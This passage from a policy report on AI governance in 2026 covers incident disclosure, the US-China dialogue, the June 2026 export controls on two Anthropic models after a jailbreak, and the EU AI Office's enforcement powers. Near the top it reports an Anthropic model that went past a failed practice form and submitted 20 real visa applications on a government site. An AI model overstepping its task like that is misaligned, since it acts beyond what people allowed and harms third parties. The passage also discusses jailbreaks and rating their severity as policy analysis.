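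| An Anthropic model submitted visa applications | May to August | October |

Companies may have told officials about incidents before they told the public. But in some cases they disclosed one only after independent researchers discovered it, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

The visa incident did little harm. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. The worry is that this went on from May to August. Officials who hear about such a failure in October have lost the chance to check other agencies' websites for the same problem in June.

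### The argument for speed

In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, says that the United States faces capable AI rivals in Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. He also says that AI amplifies existing threats to water, electricity and communications. Defenders may get little warning, because attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out.

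Encryption is a case where the harm can begin even before the dangerous capability exists. On 2 December the National Security Agency, or NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. It said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed this problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if:

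x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until somebody can break it. If a hospital needs five years to upgrade and its records must stay private for 20, some of them are at risk unless the old encryption lasts another 25 years.

Nobody knows how long it will be before current encryption can be broken, and AI may be shortening that time. But a government doesn't need to understand the mathematics of the attack to see that the time it needs to upgrade its encryption, plus the time its data must stay secret, adds up to a long period. Its lack of technical knowledge is therefore a poor reason to wait. Upgrading encryption also doesn't slow down any AI developer, and security measures that do slow developers down are much more controversial.

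### Two opposite conclusions

California's expert panel concluded that the state should regulate sooner because AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies. It wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. It would also allow limits on the use of AI to design AI. CalMatters reports that, in the same week, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

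The Trump administration fears many of the same attacks but draws the opposite conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership.

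This race argument has some force. If a hostile state had much better models than the United States, it could find flaws in American systems before American defenders could. But a national lead protects people only if defenders can use the leading models, and in July Hugging Face could not use them.

The argument also holds only if a given safeguard would shorten the lead by enough to matter and the rival would not accept a similar safeguard. Both claims can be tested to some extent.

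### What a safeguard would cost the lead

Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A one-time delay of three months would halve that lead. A rule that slowed progress by 10 per cent would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. A rule that made developers test a finished model for three months before selling it might not reduce the technical lead at all, because they could train its successor in the meantime.

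Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next could cause more delay. If each generation took six months to build and the developer stood idle for 90 days each time, it would produce two generations in 18 months while its rival produced three. That would use up the whole six-month lead. A real developer would lose less time because it would keep working with its older models, but the race argument applies best to this kind of safeguard.

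Other safeguards could lengthen the lead. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, though he did not say that a foreign state was behind it. Stealing a model's weights could erase a six-month lead in a day, so anyone who cares about the race should want strict security rules, even if the rules annoy researchers.

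Officials could measure the cost of a safeguard. For a fixed set of tests, they would record when the first American model and the first Chinese model passed each one, and treat the gap between the dates as the lead. Three findings together would be good evidence that a safeguard was costing the United States its lead:

- The gap shrinks faster after the safeguard takes effect than it did before.
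- American developers covered by the safeguard lose more ground than those it exempts.
- The loss is largest in the work that the safeguard restricts.

If the gap stayed on its earlier trend for a year or two, or shrank just as much for exempt developers, the safeguard would probably not be to blame. A company's loss is also not necessarily the country's. If Anthropic delays a model and its customers move to OpenAI, Anthropic loses business but the United States is still ahead.

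Other changes could distort this comparison. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. A safeguard adopted that month might appear to set the United States back less than it did, because the chip controls would be slowing China at the same time. Public tests also miss the more capable models that developers run internally, so the officials making the comparison would need access to them.

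Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he is right, and if chips matter as much as the administration thinks, the United States has more room for safeguards than his warnings about the race suggest.

### Talks with China

The race argument is weaker if China would accept similar safeguards. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

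Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi wanted to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China had threatened countermeasures against the chip restrictions that week, and the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also used the gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI.

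So rivalry does not rule out every joint measure, but these measures require little of either country. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement makes a developer delay a model. A joint limit on training or release would be a much better test of cooperation, because both countries would have to give something up.

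The Cold War offers some hope that rivals can agree on limits. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A limit on AI would probably face the same difficulty, since a training run looks much like any other work from outside a data centre. Governments would need people who could design a way to check compliance, and they have few such people to spare.

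Even the alert channel depends on what governments know about their own companies. The US government cannot promptly warn China about an escaped agent if the developer takes three months to report it.

### What security agencies add and what secrecy costs

The December warning about encryption shows why governments bring in security agencies. The AI companies could disclose the weaknesses privately to the NSA, which already employed cryptographers and knew how to keep a secret. The NSA also knows things about foreign spies that a civilian testing centre would not, and it has influence over military and intelligence networks. It told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the agency advised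 them to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once.

But secrecy made the warning hard to interpret. The NSA called the threat "significant", while saying in a joint statement with two other agencies that recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements may be true, but outsiders could not check either. An official would not say which companies had found the weaknesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet" (WPXI, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). By the next day, experts were urging calm and pointing out that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

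Anthropic had published a different cryptographic discovery the same week. An outside group that assesses such research reviewed it and judged the threat largely hypothetical for now. Nobody outside the briefings could assess the secret discovery.

The NSA's history shows that outside critics can be both wrong and useful. In the 1970s the agency advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks used for decades. Critics suspected that the NSA had secretly weakened the cipher's internal tables, and complained that its keys were too short. Around 1990, academics rediscovered a method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the method since 1974 and kept it secret at the government's request. But the critics were right about the keys. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than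 three days.

Secrecy therefore protected a real discovery but also made it easier for the government to dismiss a sound objection. AI evaluations carry the same risk. CAISI no longer publishes its reports on American models, so if it used a badly designed test, few people outside the government could notice.

Software security researchers have a reasonable compromise. They usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw, allow a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it, and then publish. Governments could similarly publish how often a model succeeded at a dangerous task and how severe the danger was, while withholding the method. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview stated that the model had finished the simulated attack but did not explain how to carry it out.

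### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Clayton to lead it. Its three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

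Having senior officials in one group could speed up decisions. Michael can ask the armed forces for help, and Kupor could make it easier to hire technical staff. But Trump said the Force would coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials with those instructions may find it awkward to recommend anything that slows an American company.

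The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to write its report. It commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The Force's own report is also supposed to address civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will double once before the report is due.

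The Force's leaders at first told developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, although their first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Clayton wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". The Force was also considering whether to make reporting compulsory. The day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

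By 12 November the approach had softened. At a closed meeting, officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, so that AI developers would be less afraid to report them. Bloomberg learned this from an unnamed official, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report by Egypt's Shorouk News.

Protection from liability can work if it is narrow. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but this does not cover crimes or accidents. If AI developers got similar protection only for prompt and complete reports, officials would learn more and companies would still have a reason to be careful. A general 12-month exemption would remove that reason and would also cover developers that report late.

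By early December the Force had issued statements and meeting summaries but no report. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the Force's members agreed on deadlines with the companies that had signed the White House Accord, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor. A company that misses that deadline faces no legal penalty.

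Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. A statute would at least let Congress decide when developers must report an incident and which results the public may see. The Force now sends its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, who can keep them secret, publish them or act on them without explaining why.

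## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, about a day after its Treasury secretary heard of a flaw in one of them. The US government had never before used export controls on an AI model, and it withdrew these controls 18 days later. Both sides have described what they knew and when, so the case is useful evidence on whether a government should act fast when it knows little.

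Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards are supposed to block requests that could help a hacker.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who say Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke with him that day. Jassy said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other developers' leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended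 Anthropic's Fable*, which relies on unnamed sources on both sides, reports that at least five more companies had called senior officials by the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amodei realised that the letter would force the models offline and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide.

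Officials already distrusted Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, the administration had approved the company's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the firm quickly when asked.

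Amazon's warning may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order. If officials were mainly worried about who already had Mythos, a test of the jailbreak would not have reassured them. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House did not mention Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

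Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

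### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story. American export law also covers "deemed exports", which occur when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa use either model in its San Francisco office. The letter did not tell Anthropic to turn the models off, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

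The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that certain exports need a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve these letters. This helps explain how the government moved so quickly, but it also meant that the three departments had no formal chance to ask whether anyone had checked Amazon's claim.

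The letter's legal basis was weak in several places. It relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. The regulation on military intelligence services was also an odd basis for requiring a licence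 for every Canadian.

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. But a company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to keep its model online while it waits for a court to rule, so even a legally doubtful order can keep a model offline for a few weeks.

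### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a jailbreak is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not done that. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. On this evidence, the jailbreak added little risk beyond what weaker models already posed.

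Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but outside experts mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and it had over 40 signatories by that Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The number later passed 100. The letter called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

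That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's marketing of Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the marketing is accurate, a jailbreak that unlocked all of the model's abilities would have been dangerous, and the officials were right to take the possibility seriously. But the public evidence so far favours Anthropic on how much this jailbreak unlocked.

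The officials' best argument is that they could not know on that Friday how soon the jailbreak would get worse. Researchers had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and somebody might have extended the method by Monday. Anthropic itself thinks people will probably find a universal jailbreak at some point, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause but not for a long one, because the same worry would apply to Fable 5 every day and to every other capable model.

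### Whether Anthropic had notice and refused to act

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Officials describe hours of pleading and call the export controls "a last resort" in a Politico report quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Anthropic also said publicly that the letter did not explain the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The accounts could both be true if officials pleaded for hours without explaining the threat.

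They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he declined. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's first response was "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem.

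Anthropic clearly disputed how serious the flaw was, and it did not say in its statement that day that it had offered to take Fable 5 down. But the 90-minute deadline to fix the flaw or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it, because Anthropic could hardly have fixed the flaw in an afternoon. The eventual fix required training a new classifier (a smaller AI system that spots and blocks harmful requests) and took more than one attempt.

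Anthropic and the administration also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved it, while officials say the company failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. That order was voluntary, so Anthropic did not need approval, and it is hard to see how the company could have broken the order.

Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the order, since the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind it, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes. The administration could have answered the suspicion much better by publishing a technical assessment.

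### What CAISI did

The government had more expertise than the order suggests. Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model itself days before the shutdown, and CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities.

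Kessler gave Congress a different impression. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." When a representative asked whether his own bureau had done an analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. An unnamed US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. None of these accounts says that CAISI had reproduced Amazon's jailbreak, or tried the same tasks on other models, before Lutnick sent the letter.

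If those tests had as little influence as Transformer reports, "thin expertise" is only part of the problem. A larger CAISI might have reported the same findings, and the same officials could still have ignored them.

The centre had more influence afterwards. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic on the following Monday. CAISI and the NSA said the company's first changes were not good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios, and Anthropic made more. The company says the final version blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That is a real improvement, and it might have come more slowly without the order.

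But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers, as Hugging Face found in July.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers said this about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the government needed to shut the model down. However, CAISI could no longer publish its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

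### OpenAI's turn

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, a second developer announced that it was releasing its new models only to a "small group of trusted partners". It said the government had asked for this limit and knew who the partners were. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the developer, but it was evidently OpenAI, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

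OpenAI complied with the request but called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. Axios reported that the company also said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable. In early July, a source told Axios that OpenAI was still in daily technical talks about the release. The government later approved the release.

Two weeks before the request, an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. GPT-5.6 may have reached that level, but without a published threshold, OpenAI's customers could not tell, and smaller developers could not work out whether they would be next.

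As far as public accounts show, OpenAI complied without receiving its own export order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. For the government, this is a considerable success, since one letter changed the behaviour of at least two developers.

Anthropic got its models back on similar terms. It promised to address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or it decides that Anthropic has broken its promises. The department has not said what would count as either, and the company has no right to a hearing or an appeal.

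Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and computing power, all of which CAISI badly needs. Supporters of binding rules can fairly say that the government got these by issuing the export order, after years of asking. But the offer is voluntary, so Anthropic may withdraw it if the threat of government action goes away.

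### A diagnosis before the order

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a better process for handling jailbreaks while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. When somebody reported a jailbreak, the two agencies would reproduce it, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. They would then share the findings across the government and decide what the public could safely see.

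The rating depends on four questions. Here is how they might apply to Fable 5, using only public information:

| CNAS's question | Public evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Universality: does it work on one request or many? | Anthropic called it narrow, and the officials' public accounts do not show otherwise | Probably low |
| Depth: does it work in a single exchange, a long conversation or a long autonomous task? | Neither side's public statements settle this | Unknown |
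| Unlocks: how dangerous is what the model then does? | Weaker models did the same in Anthropic's tests, and outside experts saw ordinary defensive work | Probably low |
| Diffusion: how many people could obtain or reproduce it? | Several companies reportedly found jailbreaks within days, but Amazon raised its finding privately | Perhaps moderate |

CNAS would match the response to the rating, with options ranging from patching the jailbreak, to improving safeguards generally and checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. The ratings in the table would support a quick patch and perhaps closer monitoring of users, but not a worldwide shutdown. Secret evidence could change this, particularly if it showed that the jailbreak worked in long autonomous tasks. The questions would also not reveal a problem with who had access to Mythos, which needs a different investigation.

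Anthropic is drafting its own severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has many of the same criteria, though it measures how much effort an attack would take and omits depth. A shared scale would be useful, but the developer shouldn't apply it, because it has a strong reason to give its own product a low score. The NSA may be inclined to give a high score, since it reportedly wanted export controls before Amazon found anything, which is a good reason to involve CAISI as well.

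A diagnosis can be quick. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Government testers with Amazon's report and access to several models could probably have checked this claim over the weekend.

### Whether acting fast was better than doing nothing

An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the shutdown matters more than the decision to start it. Suppose that on 12 June officials thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the jailbreak gave attackers everything Mythos could do. If it did, leaving Fable 5 online would cause 30 units of damage a day. Shutting it down would cause users a loss of 1 unit a day.

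The expected damage from leaving the model online is 3 a day and the loss from shutting it down is 1 a day, so officials should shut it down even though they will probably turn out to be wrong. Suppose two days of testing then lower the chance of damage to 1 per cent. The expected damage falls to 0.3 a day, which is less than the loss from the shutdown, so the model should go back online. The shutdown has caused a total loss of 2, compared with 18 if nobody does the tests and it lasts 18 days.

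With these numbers, a shutdown makes sense whenever the chance of a serious jailbreak is above about 3 per cent. An official with no technical help could easily believe the chance is that high. So ignorance can justify a short emergency order, but not leaving it in place without trying to learn more. A law could let the government suspend a model for 72 hours, with the order lapsing unless CAISI confirmed the danger in writing. In this example, that would limit the loss from a false alarm to 3.

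Supporters of binding rules can point out that the government went from a warning to an order in about a day, which shows that it can act quickly even when legislation is slow. They want the government to publish criteria for using this power. Warner wants Congress to write a framework for testing and approving models, and Anthropic accepted in a statement on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. But Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

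People who favour waiting see the export order as an example of the harm a government can do when it acts on a claim it has not properly checked. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had shown it would "arbitrarily and abruptly" take America's best models away from foreign users. That undermines its own programme to promote American AI abroad. But the administration's own restraint lasted only ten days after the order of 2 June, so a policy of leaving developers alone needs a plan for how the government will respond to the first alarming warning it receives.

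The episode suggests that Winter and Bullock's remedy is incomplete. The government already had a testing centre, but the officials who made the decision seem to have paid it little attention. Building capacity would have helped more if the law had required Lutnick to get a technical finding before he signed, or within a few days afterwards.

The episode also somewhat strengthens the case for outside evaluators. Moussouris and the other experts gave the public a diagnosis within three days, which the government never did. But she had to rely on the company under investigation for her copy of the research. An independent body with a standing right to see such reports would have been more credible, and officials could have consulted it on the Friday morning.

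## The European Union's experience of legislating before it could enforce

When the US government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 without a statute on frontier AI, the European Union had a statute that it could not yet enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained powers over developers of general-purpose models more than five years later, in August 2026. If agencies learn mainly by supervising, as some supporters of binding rules claim, the EU AI Office should have gained expertise as its authority grew.

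### A law that changed halfway

The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It contained no rules for models that can do many things. These did not fit a law organised around uses, because the same chatbot can write poems and rank job applicants. Legislators had begun to discuss such models by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT's popularity made the gap hard to ignore.

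In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of these models. That November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on fairly short legal duties, with a code of practice to fill in the details. Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force that August.

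| Step | Date set in the Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice ready | 2 May 2025 | Ten weeks late, on 10 July 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | On time |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software begin | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products begin | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

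The rules that legislators added late have stayed much closer to schedule than the rules the Commission had been working on since 2021. The code of practice probably explains much of this. In effect, the Act let the EU use expertise that its own staff lacked. The Commission asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and they finished in about ten months.

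The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary and is one way for a developer to show that it is obeying the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The experts published the code 23 days before the duties began, which left developers little time to read it or change how they worked.

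### Four powers and what they demand

The Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, four powers over developers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the legal side of each. The technical demands in the last column are harder to meet than the legal ones.

| Power | What the office may do | What it needs to use the power well |
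|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, reports on a model and summaries of its training data | People who can tell what a complete answer would contain |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | Secure computers, sound tests, and people skilled at drawing out what a model can do |
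| Request measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Evidence that the model causes the risk and that the measure would reduce it |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Proof that would survive a challenge in the EU's courts |

Suppose a developer tells the office that its safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack. An official would need to know the field to ask who wrote the requests, how many times the testers tried each one and whether they rephrased the ones that failed. The same knowledge matters in later steps, because one of the two grounds for an evaluation is that the developer's information was insufficient, and an official has to recognise that it was. The other ground is a suspected systemic risk, for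 example after an alert from the office's scientific advisers.

A recall needs the strongest evidence and may achieve the least, since it does not reach weights that people have already downloaded.

The office can also settle. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Settling is quick and avoids going to court. It also suits an office that could not have proved its case, and the developer may well know that when deciding how much to offer.

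### Hiring for the job

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025), before legislators had formally adopted the Act. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff at the office, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). He wanted more than 200.

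By July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, a Commission official told Soares. If the categories are comparable, the number of people working on the Act more than doubled in 19 months. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary answer in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

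That is real growth, but the safety team is about the size of the FAA office that failed to supervise Boeing properly, and it has to supervise several developers. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, Christoph reports. The office has also lost at least two staff to UK AISI, who moved in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article puts the British institute's initial funding at more than double the office's €46.5 million.

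AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says the office is already adding 38 staff, but Soares reports that the Commission has only proposed them and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific, so the office probably began enforcing the Act without them.

The office can fill some gaps with contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The EU's rigid pay scales don't apply to contractors, but they come from the same small pool of evaluators that developers hire from.

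The Act also provides for a Scientific Panel, which now has 60 independent experts and can send the office formal alerts about systemic risks. The panel had only "recently" met for the first time when enforcement began, two years after the Act entered into force, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office had also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, to help with testing.

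### Access to the 2026 models

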